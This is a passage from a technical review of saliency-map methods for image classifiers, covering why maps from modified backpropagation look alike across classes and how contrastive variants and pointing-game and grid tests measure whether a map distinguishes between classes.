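The vector $e_c$ has a 1 at class $c$ and zeros elsewhere, so it picks out column $c$ of the product. Two classes can have differently shaped maps only if their columns point in different directions.

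A small example shows what happens to those columns. Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the first column belongs to "cat" and the second to "dog". With one layer, "cat" puts 70% of its relevance on the first pixel and "dog" puts 40% there. Each further layer multiplies that gap by 0.3.

| Layers | "Cat" column | "Dog" column | Gap |
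|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) | 0.0024 |

If the logits are 10 for "cat" and 8 for "dog", the maps after five layers are (5.72, 4.28) and (4.56, 3.44). The "cat" map has larger values, but each pixel's share of the total relevance is almost the same in both maps. Once display software divides each map by its maximum, the second pixel is 0.747 in the "cat" map and 0.754 in the "dog" map, a difference of about two steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

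Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove a general version of this. Let $A_1, A_2, \dots$ be non-negative matrices that approach a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, then

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = \bar{c}\,\gamma^T$$

The right-hand side is a rank-one matrix, so each column is $\bar c$ times the corresponding entry of $\gamma$. Any starting vector $v$ at the top gives $(\gamma^T v)\,\bar c$, so the choice of class affects only the overall scale.

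In geometric terms, the proof starts with the cone spanned by the columns of the first matrix. Every column of the product is a positive mixture of those columns, so it lies inside the cone, and each further matrix narrows the cone until only one direction is left. The theorem has to exclude matrices whose columns are at right angles, such as the identity matrix. The identity's columns never mix, so a product of identity matrices keeps "cat" and "dog" apart at any depth.

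A real network has a finite number of layers, so the theorem gives only a tendency, and the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated the convergence with random matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16. The product of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications its columns were identical up to rounding error.

Convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones. A 1-by-1 convolution doesn't move relevance between positions, so the columns for different positions stay orthogonal and convergence happens only within each position. Larger kernels overlap and mix neighbouring positions. The last layers of ResNet-50 work on a 7-by-7 grid, so a few 3-by-3 convolutions can mix positions across much of the image.

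Negative entries can prevent the convergence, but they don't always. Putting minus signs on the 0.4 and the 0.3 in the example still makes the columns approach a single line just as fast, with "cat" and "dog" pointing in opposite directions along it.

### The measurements by Sixt and colleagues

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on 200 validation images, using VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. In the random-logit test, they computed one map for the true class and another for a randomly chosen class, then compared the two with SSIM. The converging methods scored very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

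Sixt and colleagues compared the LRP-α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16. The two maps look identical. After scaling both to the range from 0 to 1, they found that the difference between them had an L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of 0.000371.

A second measurement, cosine similarity convergence, shows where the information is lost. The test replaces the relevance at a chosen upper layer with a random vector, propagates it downwards, then repeats this with a second one. If the two vectors become more alike on the way down, the layers they pass through are discarding the difference between them. Five random vectors per picture gave 1,000 paths. On the large networks, all but two of the modified rules reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, although a version of LRP that weights negative contributions heavily converged less strongly on VGG-16 and produced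 noisy maps. Even in the six-layer network, the median for LRP-α1β0 was above 0.999999.

The two exceptions were DeepLIFT and basic LRP, which is equivalent to gradient times input on these networks. Results reported for "LRP" are therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter names the rule.

In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the cosine separately at each position. A cosine near 1 means that the pattern at each position no longer depends on the starting vector, but the relative brightness of regions could still depend on it. They found this on VGG-16 with a common mixture that uses basic LRP in the fully connected layers and the positive rule in the convolutional ones. The upper layers could still brighten or dim whole regions of the map, but they could not change which details stood out within a region. On ResNet-50, the mixture did not prevent convergence across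 the whole map.

DeepLIFT propagates differences between the activations for the real picture and those for a reference picture, such as a blurred copy. It keeps positive and negative relevance in separate accounts, but each account feeds the other. The positive account at one layer collects positive relevance through positive weights and negative relevance through negative weights:

$$r_l^{+} = M_{>0} \odot \left(W_l^{+T} r_{l+1}^{+} + W_l^{-T} r_{l+1}^{-}\right)$$

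Here $M_{>0}$ selects the units whose activation is above its reference value. Sixt and colleagues then removed the exchange between positive and negative contributions, so that each used only weights of its own sign. The theory predicts that this altered DeepLIFT converges, because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative, and the altered version did converge. This is stronger evidence for the theory than the list of failing methods, because the two versions of DeepLIFT differ only in this exchange.

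The theorem only partly explains why some other methods converge. PatternAttribution, which weights each connection by an estimate of the signal in the data, converged, but Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it must, so they relied on measurements of a single set of trained patterns.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) had earlier proposed another cause in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. On the forward pass, the ReLU units and the pooling layers (which keep only the largest value in each small window) determine which lower units can receive relevance. Gu and colleagues argued that the maps come out alike because these units are the same whichever class the backward pass starts from. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation because ordinary gradients pass through the same ReLU and pooling choices, yet their maps change with the class. A method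 can therefore give the same available pixels different values for different classes.

### Guided backpropagation partly redraws the picture

The rank-one theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because its extra condition on the returning signal makes the backward pass nonlinear. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, studied guided backpropagation and deconvnet, a related method that applies only the condition on the returning signal. According to Gu and colleagues, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the maps highlight any recognisable foreground object, whichever output the signal starts from.

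Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain this by analysing a network with one convolutional layer and random Gaussian weights. Take a patch $y$ of the picture and a filter $w_i$ that connects to class $c$ with weight $V_{ic}$. Guided backpropagation adds the filter to the map only if the filter responded to the patch and $V_{ic}$ is positive. With many filters, the average approaches

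$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_{ic}, 0)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[w_i^T y > 0] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[\max(V,0)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w^T y > 0]\big] \;\propto\; \frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

The filters that responded to a patch all point partly in its direction. Their components perpendicular to the patch cancel on average, leaving a vector along the patch. Adding up the overlapping patches approximately reconstructs the image. The class enters only through $V_{ic}$, whose positive part has the same average for every class, so the reconstruction doesn't depend on the class. With ordinary gradients, $V_{ic}$ keeps its sign and averages to zero, so the reconstruction cancels out and leaves noise that does depend on the class.

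The recovery works because convolutional filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer copy than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, each of which had to match an entire picture.

Deconvnet does not check whether a filter responded, and in the simplest network, which has no max-pooling, it produces noise. Adding max-pooling supplies most of the missing check, because the largest value in a window nearly always comes from a filter that responded. Nie and colleagues suggest the exceptions as one reason for the texture-like artefacts in deconvnet maps.

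Unlike random filters, trained filters recover only part of the image. Early filters respond to edges, so patches without edges are lost, and later layers remove more. For VGG-16, Nie and colleagues argue that what remains is nearly the same for every unit in the first fully connected layer, so any positive mixture of those units gives nearly the same map. As evidence, they show that two randomly chosen units have similar histograms of weights. But two units can have the same histogram with their weights in different places, so this step is weaker than the proof for random networks.

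Their measurements on the trained network are better evidence. For each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, they picked two classes at random and computed the L2 distance between the maps for those classes. The average distance was much larger for gradient maps than for guided backpropagation or deconvnet. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the other two methods' maps still showed a panda.

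Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, objected that guided backpropagation does retain some information about the class. They adapted a VGG16 network to PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs that often contain several kinds of object. For every picture with more than one label, they made a map for each labelled class and compared the maps in pairs. They first reduced each map to zero and non-zero pixels. The share of pixels on which two maps agreed was close to 1 for all pairs. They then compared the average values $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the unscaled maps:

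$$\text{Avg-Diff} = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{\max(m_1, m_2)}$$

This ranged from 0 to 0.8. Gu and Tresp conclude that the maps differ in their values and that the usual scaling before display hides the difference.

The second measurement is weaker evidence than claimed, because multiplying a map by five gives an Avg-Diff of 0.8 without changing what the map highlights.

In their next experiment, Gu and Tresp divided each map by its sum, separately for each colour channel, then subtracted the map of the other class and kept the positive values. Two maps that differ only in scale would cancel completely. They tested the resulting maps on images that an attacker had altered to make the network misclassify them. Disturbing the pixels marked by these maps restored the network's accuracy better than disturbing those marked by the other methods. Guided backpropagation therefore seems to retain some spatial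 information about the class, but this information is too faint to see in an ordinary heatmap.

### The alignment account

The two explanations so far apply to different methods, yet the maps look similar. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) propose a common cause in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They define alignment as the cosine between the map and the input image, and show that guided backpropagation, the $z^+$-rule and a related method, RectGrad, all drop terms from the gradient in a way that brings the backpropagated signal closer to the layer's activations. They call such a rule a negative filtering rule.

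Their first theorem applies to a network with one hidden layer and many random filters. If the filters are independent, have mean zero and are equally likely to point in any direction, every negative filtering rule returns approximately the input image. Nie and colleagues assumed Gaussian weights, which are one case of this, so the theorem needs a weaker assumption. It also covers more methods.

The second theorem concerns depth and applies when a layer's filters are at right angles to each other and equally long. If the signal arriving from above is perfectly aligned with the layer's activations, the map below is at least as well aligned with the input as it would be for a random signal. Zheng and colleagues infer that alignment at one layer improves alignment at the next, so a deep network gradually moves the map towards the picture. When they replaced the ordinary gradient rule with a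 modified one in more and more layers of VGG16, starting from the top, the alignment rose steadily.

According to the rank-one account of Sixt and colleagues, the lower layers have already reduced everything to one direction, so no change in the upper layers should alter the shape of the map. The alignment account instead predicts that the map will change if the signal from above is no longer aligned with the activations. Zheng and colleagues tested this by setting most of the upper weights to zero instead of replacing them with random numbers. In a fully connected layer, for example, they kept only 0.25% of the inputs. Much of the content of the maps disappeared, which they take as evidence against the rank-one account.

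The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. Convolutional layers converge mainly within each position, so even under the rank-one account, the upper layers can brighten or dim whole regions. Deleting almost all the inputs can leave many regions with no relevance to pass down. It can also produce matrices with zero columns or columns at right angles, which the assumptions of Sixt and colleagues' theorem rule out.

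Zheng and colleagues checked the assumptions of the second alignment theorem and found that the random network met them well. The trained network met them less well, because its filters were more alike and varied more in length, and its alignment was also weaker. The theory therefore fits random networks better than the trained networks that people want to explain. Still, the two accounts are compatible for the $z^+$-rule. Convergence to rank one explains why the "cat" and "dog" maps agree with each other, and alignment explains why the map they share resembles the photograph.

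### Explaining one class against another

If two maps are nearly the same, subtracting one from the other should leave what separates the classes. Contrastive LRP, the method Gu and colleagues proposed, subtracts a map for an artificial opposite class, such as "not zebra". They construct this class in two ways. One spreads the zebra's score evenly over all the other classes and propagates it from there. The other reverses the sign of the weights leading to "zebra". In both cases the final map is

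$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

where $R_{\text{dual}}$ is the map for the opposite class. In a picture with a zebra and an elephant, ordinary LRP marked both animals for either class, while contrastive LRP marked only the animal it was asked about.

In the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Gu and colleagues also replaced a 9 by 9 patch around each saliency map's brightest point with average pixel values and measured how far the true class's score fell.

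| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

The subtraction increased the fall in the score by more than a quarter on AlexNet but by only about 4 to 5% on VGG16, where guided backpropagation did better than every version of LRP. Guided backpropagation nearly ignores the class, yet it won on VGG16 in an experiment that Gu and colleagues present as a test of discriminativeness. Most of these pictures have one main object, and a map that marks the object's most striking detail will lower the score without separating the object's class from any other.

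Sixt and colleagues object that the subtraction does not stop the maps from converging. In the two-pixel example, the difference between the maps after five layers is (0.0024, −0.0024). Contrastive LRP would show the first pixel at full brightness, although it represents only about a quarter of one per cent of the relevance. They make a similar point about contrastive excitation backprop, which subtracts at the final layer. It responds more to the class, but the difference would fade again if there were more fully connected layers below that point.

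Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, subtract a weighted average of the maps for all the other classes. With $\phi^t$ for the map of the target class $t$:

$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{\exp S_s}{\sum_{k \neq t} \exp S_k}$$

The strongest rivals have the largest weights. For gradients, the result is the derivative of the probability divided by $P_t(1-P_t)$, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as any map made from the probability. In particular, the formula makes the maps for two dominant classes nearly negatives of each other, so a class-swap test on them is not informative.

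Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments with a VGG-16 network that identifies 200 species of bird. They chose images in which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions that a map marked as positive, or only those it marked as negative, and blurred the rest. The table shows the average probability of the mapped class, calculated over only the two most likely classes.

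| Map and regions kept | First choice | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.712 | 0.288 |
| Grad-CAM, positive | 0.747 | 0.461 |
| Weighted Grad-CAM, positive | 0.858 | 0.759 |
| Grad-CAM, negative | 0.428 | 0.402 |
| Weighted Grad-CAM, negative | 0.271 | 0.199 |

Blurring can make a network less certain and push both shares towards 0.5, whichever regions the map marks. That could account for most of the changes with ordinary Grad-CAM, including the runner-up's rise to 0.402 when only the evidence against it remained. It could not account for the weighted results, because the runner-up overtook the first choice when only the runner-up's positive regions remained.

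The repeated experiment gave numbers close to the original ones, but the negative areas in its heatmaps were much larger. Eriksson and colleagues suspect an undocumented difference in how Wang and Wang drew the maps. They also found an error in a published equation and learned from Wang and Wang that one experiment had used a step limit three times the stated value.

*Finer-CAM* (2025) applies the contrast to methods of the Grad-CAM family and to classes that look alike. It changes the score to be explained from $S_c$ to a difference such as $S_c - \gamma S_d$, where $d$ is a similar class and the user sets the strength $\gamma$. In the earlier four-patch example, the "cat" row was (4, 6, 0, 0) for ears, fur, grass and collar. With "dog" as the reference and $\gamma = 0.5$, it becomes (3.5, 3, 0, −0.5), and with $\gamma = 1$ the fur value falls to zero. The method needs the classifier's weights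 for the reference class but no image of it. In one case, a comparison with the grandala, a blue Himalayan bird, shifted the map to the wings. Grad-CAM maps have not converged to a single direction, so they retain more differences between classes for the subtraction to isolate than maps from the $z^+$-rule do.

All three repairs change the question. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?", and Wang, Wang and colleagues also treat the second as a separate, more complex question in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (2023). They argue that an explanation of one class alone is inherently insufficient, because the features it marks may matter just as much for other classes.

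The reproduction by Eriksson and colleagues shows that explaining a class's logit and explaining its probability can give different answers. On nine networks, they changed pictures slightly in the direction given by each kind of gradient map. Following the ordinary map raised the target class's logit more, while following the weighted map raised its probability more and also raised the network's accuracy.

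A contrastive map can give a low score to a patch that the prediction depends on. Suppose we add a third class, "teapot", to the four-patch example. The logits are 10 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 5 for "teapot", and the "teapot" logit doesn't depend on any of the patches. Wang and Wang's formula gives "dog" a weight of about 0.95, so in the "cat" map the fur scores only 0.28, while the ears score 3.05. The fur's score is low because it adds the same amount to "cat" and "dog". Yet hiding the fur lowers "cat" to 4 and "dog" to 2, so the network predicts "teapot".

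## Does the map mark the right object when several are present?

A map can change with the target class and still highlight the wrong place. A method that marked the dog for "cat" and the cat for "dog" would produce two maps with no pixels in common, so it would pass the class-swap test as easily as a correct method. A class-discriminative map has to highlight the evidence for the target class, and experimenters can only check this if they know roughly where that evidence is. Photographs with several labelled objects show this approximately, and collages give more control because the experimenter chooses where each object goes.

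### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, proposed a test that uses a single point from each map. They choose an object in a photograph, compute the map for its class and find the point where the map is highest. If that point lies on any labelled object of the class, it counts as a hit, and otherwise as a miss. The accuracy for a class is the fraction of its points that are hits, and the final score is the average over classes. The map doesn't need to cover the whole object. The network doesn't need to predict the class either, because the label comes from the annotators.

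Zhang and colleagues ran this "pointing game" on 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, which marks objects with boxes, and about 40,000 from COCO, which outlines 80 kinds of object. One of the methods produced maps only seven cells across, so they widened every labelled region by 15 pixels on every side to make the comparison fairer. This helps small objects most, because an object 20 pixels square grows to about 50 pixels square, or about six times the area.

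The game is trivial when one large object fills the picture. They therefore also reported results on a difficult subset, in which the target class covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other labelled class is present. The table gives the percentage accuracy for GoogLeNet. The first row is a control that always points at the centre. CAM is the predecessor of Grad-CAM.

| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
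|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Deconvnet | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

On the full VOC set, pointing at the centre of the image is right 69.5% of the time, so most of the gradient's 79.3% can be matched without using the network. The difficult subset separates the methods better, though even there LRP on an older network scored 41.3%, slightly below pointing at the centre.

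The centre is a weak control for a test of class discrimination, though. Suppose a picture contains a cat and a dog, and a method marks the cat whatever the target class. Playing the game once for each class gives one hit and one miss, so the method scores 50% without telling the objects apart. Such a method would probably score lower on the difficult subset, because the target is small and the other object may be more prominent, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure this. Deconvnet's 49.4% is therefore weak evidence that its maps depend on the class, even though it beats the centre point. The 72.3% for contrastive excitation backprop is much better evidence.

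Zhang and colleagues also applied the contrastive subtraction to other methods. Deconvnet's score rose from 49.4% to 67.7% on the difficult VOC pictures, so its maps contain some information about where each class is, as Gu and Tresp later found for guided backpropagation. The subtraction left nothing of the gradient maps, because they use absolute values, which make the map for "elephant" identical to the map for an artificial class "not elephant". The highest value in a gradient map for "cat" can therefore fall on a dog if the dog is strong evidence against "cat".

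Some maps that the game counts as misses may be accurate. In one picture, the map for "sink" peaked on the faucet, and in another the maps confused skis with ski poles. Zhang and colleagues point out that these objects usually appear together. If the network has learned to use a faucet as evidence for a sink, a map that peaks on the faucet correctly shows that evidence.

Small scoring choices also matter. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in the supplement to *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, obtained slightly different scores for the same methods and traced the difference to resizing every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. Ties are a bigger problem. Quantus, a widely used package, counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the highest value lies on the object. LIME and KernelSHAP give one value to a whole patch of the picture, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can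 share the maximum. *Playing the network backward* (2026) replaced this rule with the expected score of a pixel drawn at random from those tied, and most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP disappeared.

Selvaraju and colleagues modified the game to include classes that are absent from the picture. They computed maps for the network's five most likely classes and rejected a class if its map's highest value was below a threshold. A correct rejection counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and contrastive excitation backprop 60.30%. These scores partly reflect how well a map's overall strength indicates whether a class is present, rather than where it is. Grad-CAM's values tend to grow with the logit, while excitation backprop starts every map from a total of 1. The network's logits alone could be enough to reject many absent classes.

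### Guessing the class from the map

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether people could tell which class a map was for. They took VOC 2007 photographs with exactly two labelled classes and made a map for each class, using VGG-16 and AlexNet. They showed the maps to 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked which of the two objects each map depicted. The study used 360 maps, covering 90 image-class pairs with four methods, and each map received nine answers.

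| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
| Deconvnet | 53.33% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| Deconvnet multiplied by Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

Guessing gives 50%. Multiplying by Grad-CAM clearly helped, but people were still wrong about four times in ten.

Each percentage rests on 810 answers. If these were independent, the standard error would be about 1.8 percentage points. But nine people who look at the same map will often agree. If they always agreed, there would effectively be 90 answers, and the standard error would be 5.3 points. In that case, the 44% for guided backpropagation would be compatible with guessing, and the 61% would be about two standard errors above chance.

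The study did not include the plain Grad-CAM heatmap. Without the photograph underneath, a blurred patch of colour would not show what kind of object it covers. The workers had to recognise the object from the fine detail that guided backpropagation or deconvnet supplied, so an accurate map with unclear detail would also have led to wrong answers.

### Grids of pictures

With a collage, nobody has to outline the objects, and the background of each picture is part of the target region. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, introduced the grid pointing game alongside a new type of network. The experimenter takes pictures from different classes, all of which the network classifies confidently, and arranges them in an $n$ by $n$ grid. The network receives the grid as one large image. The score for the class in cell $i$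 is the share of positive importance that falls in that cell:

$$L_i = \frac{T_i}{T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_{n^2}}$$

Here $T_j$ is the total of the map's positive values in cell $j$. A perfect map scores 1. A map with the same value everywhere scores $1/n^2$, or 0.25 in a 2 by 2 grid.

For example, suppose a grid contains a cat, a dog, a car and a teapot, and adding up the values of the "cat" map within each cell gives these totals:

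| Cell | Positive values | Negative values |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 12 | −2 |
| Dog | 5 | −3 |
| Car | 2 | −6 |
| Teapot | 1 | −7 |

The positive values add up to 20, so the score for "cat" is 12/20 = 0.6. If the method returned this same map for every class, its scores for the four classes would be 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. These scores add up to 1, so their average is 0.25.

Any map that ignores the class averages 0.25, provided the experimenter tests all four classes in each grid. This makes a misleadingly high score harder to get on the grid than in the pointing game. An edge map and a blob in the centre both average 0.25, and redrawn noise averages about the same. Only the outline from a separate segmentation model would still score close to 1.

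Arias-Duart, Parés and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, use a similar score, Focus, on mosaics with two pictures of the target class and two of other classes. The target class occupies half the area, so the chance score is 0.5. They also look for faults in the network by finding the pairs of classes with the lowest average Focus and having a person inspect the best and worst mosaics for each pair. If the map for one class marks pictures of another, the network may be relying on a visual feature that both classes share.

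This use of Focus assumes that the saliency method is accurate, whereas a test of the method assumes that the network separates the classes. A low score alone could come from an inaccurate saliency method or a network that confuses the classes. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, therefore recommend reading the scores together with the network's accuracy.

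Fresz and colleagues extended Focus to negative values. They count positive importance as true positive in target cells and false positive elsewhere, and negative importance as false negative in target cells and true negative elsewhere. In the example above, with the minus signs dropped, the totals are 12 true positive, 8 false positive, 2 false negative and 16 true negative. The precision, which is the Focus score, is 12/(12 + 8) = 0.6, the sensitivity is 12/(12 + 2) = 0.86, and the specificity is 16/(16 + 8) = 0.67. Sensitivity and specificity mean little for a method that gives almost only positive values, because its sensitivity is close to 1 and its specificity close to 0 wherever the importance falls. This is why B-cos, a network design with built-in maps, had very low specificity despite its high precision.

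They then borrowed two checks from psychological testing. For the first, they treated each mosaic as a judge that ranks the saliency methods, and measured how well the judges agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every mosaic gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. On ResNet-50, the precision rankings had an alpha of 0.88 for mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On VGG-11, no alpha for precision reached 0.6.

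For the second check, they used Spearman correlation to test whether different methods did badly on the same mosaics. Most correlations were below 0.8, but they came close to 1 for some methods, including Grad-CAM and SHAP, on mosaics of two similar breeds, the Bernese mountain dog and the Greater Swiss mountain dog. All methods did badly on these mosaics, as one would expect if the network itself could not reliably tell the breeds apart.

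A high alpha means that the ranking is repeatable, but the best-ranked method may not give the most accurate maps. Fresz and colleagues acknowledge that a method could get a perfect score by marking a single pixel in a target cell, or by marking a background found only in pictures of the target class. No method did well on all their scores. On ResNet-50 and the full set of ImageNet classes, the highest average specificity was below 0.6.

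### Cutting the connections between cells

A more basic problem with the grid pointing game is that any cell can raise any logit. The network's convolutional layers process all four pictures together, and the network then averages the results over all positions to get one logit per class. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The network classified each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid, covering parts of the second dog changed the logit for the first. In that case, a map for the first dog's class that marks both dogs is accurate, but the grid pointing game lowers its score for marking the second.

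Their solution, DiFull, prevents this by passing each of the four pictures through the convolutional layers separately and giving each one its own classification head, the part of the network that turns features into logits. The logit from the top-left head can't depend on the other three pictures, so any importance a map assigns to them is wrong, whatever the network has learned. Covering a cell with a black square would be less reliable, because the network could still respond to the square's shape or position.

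In a milder version, DiPart, the convolutional layers still process the whole grid, but each head uses only the positions that correspond to its own cell. The cells can influence one another mainly near their borders. In both versions, the bottom-right picture has the same class as the top-left one. A method that marks everything resembling the target class will mark both, even though only one can affect the logit.

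Rao and colleagues first tested VGG11 and ResNet18. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), Rao, Böhle and Schiele extended the tests to seven convolutional networks and added LRP. They used ImageNet pictures that the network had classified with a probability of at least 0.99, and computed 2,000 maps per method for each test. They computed every map at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. DiPart gave very similar results to DiFull.

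| Method | Grid pointing game, input | Grid pointing game, last layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Near chance | Poor | Near perfect |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Near chance | Good | Near perfect |
| LRP, positive rule in convolutional layers | Good | Good | Near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Very poor | Good | Marks both copies of the class |
| Occlusion | Poor | Better | Good |
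| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Much of the apparent difference between methods comes from the layer where they are applied. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last layer and integrated gradients to the pixels, so Grad-CAM explains a much smaller part of the network. Integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the last layer. When Grad-CAM was applied to the input, it marked edges across all four pictures.

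Guided backpropagation scores nearly perfectly on DiFull, even though its maps hardly change with the class, because each DiFull logit is connected to only one cell and the gradient to the other cells is exactly zero. A method that starts from the right head and follows the connections can't mark the wrong cell, even if it would give the same map for every class in that head. DiFull therefore tests whether a map respects the network's connections. The grid pointing game tests class discrimination, and guided backpropagation does badly on it. Rao and colleagues describe passing DiFull as necessary for a good method but not sufficient, because it can't check where the importance falls within the cell.

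Grad-CAM's failure on DiFull follows from its formula. Suppose a feature map that responds to corgi faces is 1 in the two corgi cells and 0 in the other two. Only the top-left cell affects the logit, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all four cells to get a weight of 0.25, then multiplies the whole feature map by that weight. Both corgis get the value 0.25, so the score is 0.5 instead of 1.

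This error doesn't occur at the last layer of an ordinary ResNet. As Rebuffi and colleagues point out, such a network averages its last feature maps over all positions before classifying, so the gradient is the same at every position and Grad-CAM's averaging loses nothing. In such a network, both corgis would contribute to the logit, so the map should mark both. The DiFull result is relevant to networks that treat positions differently, such as Rao and colleagues' example of a model that has learned to rely on one fixed region of the picture.

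RISE did badly for another reason. It hides random parts of the grid, and a pixel in the wrong cell gets the same credit as a pixel in the right one whenever both are visible. With 1,000 random masks, chance differences in credit don't average out completely. About half of its maps on the grids were noisy and poorly placed.

### How LRP and smoothing raise the score

LRP had the best results in the grid pointing game, although its positive rule tends to produce the same map for every class. Rao and colleagues used a version that applies the basic rule, with a small stabilising term, in the fully connected layers and the positive rule in most of the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that on VGG-16 such a mixture can still brighten or dim whole regions, and the grid score measures only how much importance each quarter of the image receives.

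Rao and colleagues then varied how strongly LRP favours positive contributions, using a parameter $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$ the rule treats positive and negative contributions equally, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the positive rule. Maps at the input localised poorly for values up to 0.01 but scored high for larger values. They attribute this to the last layer, which already has positive relevance in the right cell. Favouring positive contributions preserves the sign of that relevance down to the pixels. On this account, the high score at the input comes largely from the last layer, and the map leaves out most of what negative contributions do in between. They also show that rewriting the network in a suitable equivalent form can make LRP assign high relevance to pixels with no influence on the logit.

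The poor scores for integrated gradients at the input also need careful interpretation, because the formula drops negative values before summing. Suppose the target cell contains +7 and −3, and each of the other three cells contains +5 and −5. The score is 7/22 = 0.32, close to chance. But the net values are 4 in the target cell and 0 in the others, so summing within each cell first would give a perfect score of 1.

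Blurring the map has a similar effect, because nearby positive and negative values cancel. Rao and colleagues blurred integrated gradients maps on VGG19 with a 257-pixel-wide window, using grids 448 pixels wide. The blurred maps at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring also raised the correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.3 to 0.78, so they tended to succeed on the same grids. The unblurred maps therefore already contained the right information at a coarse scale. Blurring did not help gradient times input on ResNets or on a VGG network with batch normalisation, a step that recentres the activations around zero. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the recentring, which makes the sign of each contribution close to random.

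### Unnatural images and newer networks

The networks were trained on single photographs, so a grid of four subjects with sharp internal borders is unlike their training images. This matters less for failures on DiFull, because importance in a disconnected cell is an error however odd the image looks, and Grad-CAM's errors there follow from its formula. A good score on a grid, however, may not carry over to ordinary photographs. On a ResNet, each picture in a 448-pixel grid covers 7 by 7 positions in the last layer, so even a coarse map can keep the classes apart. In a normal 224-pixel photograph, two animals side by side have to share 49 positions, and one may cover part of the other. The pointing game on COCO includes such scenes, but the experimenter doesn't know which regions the network used.

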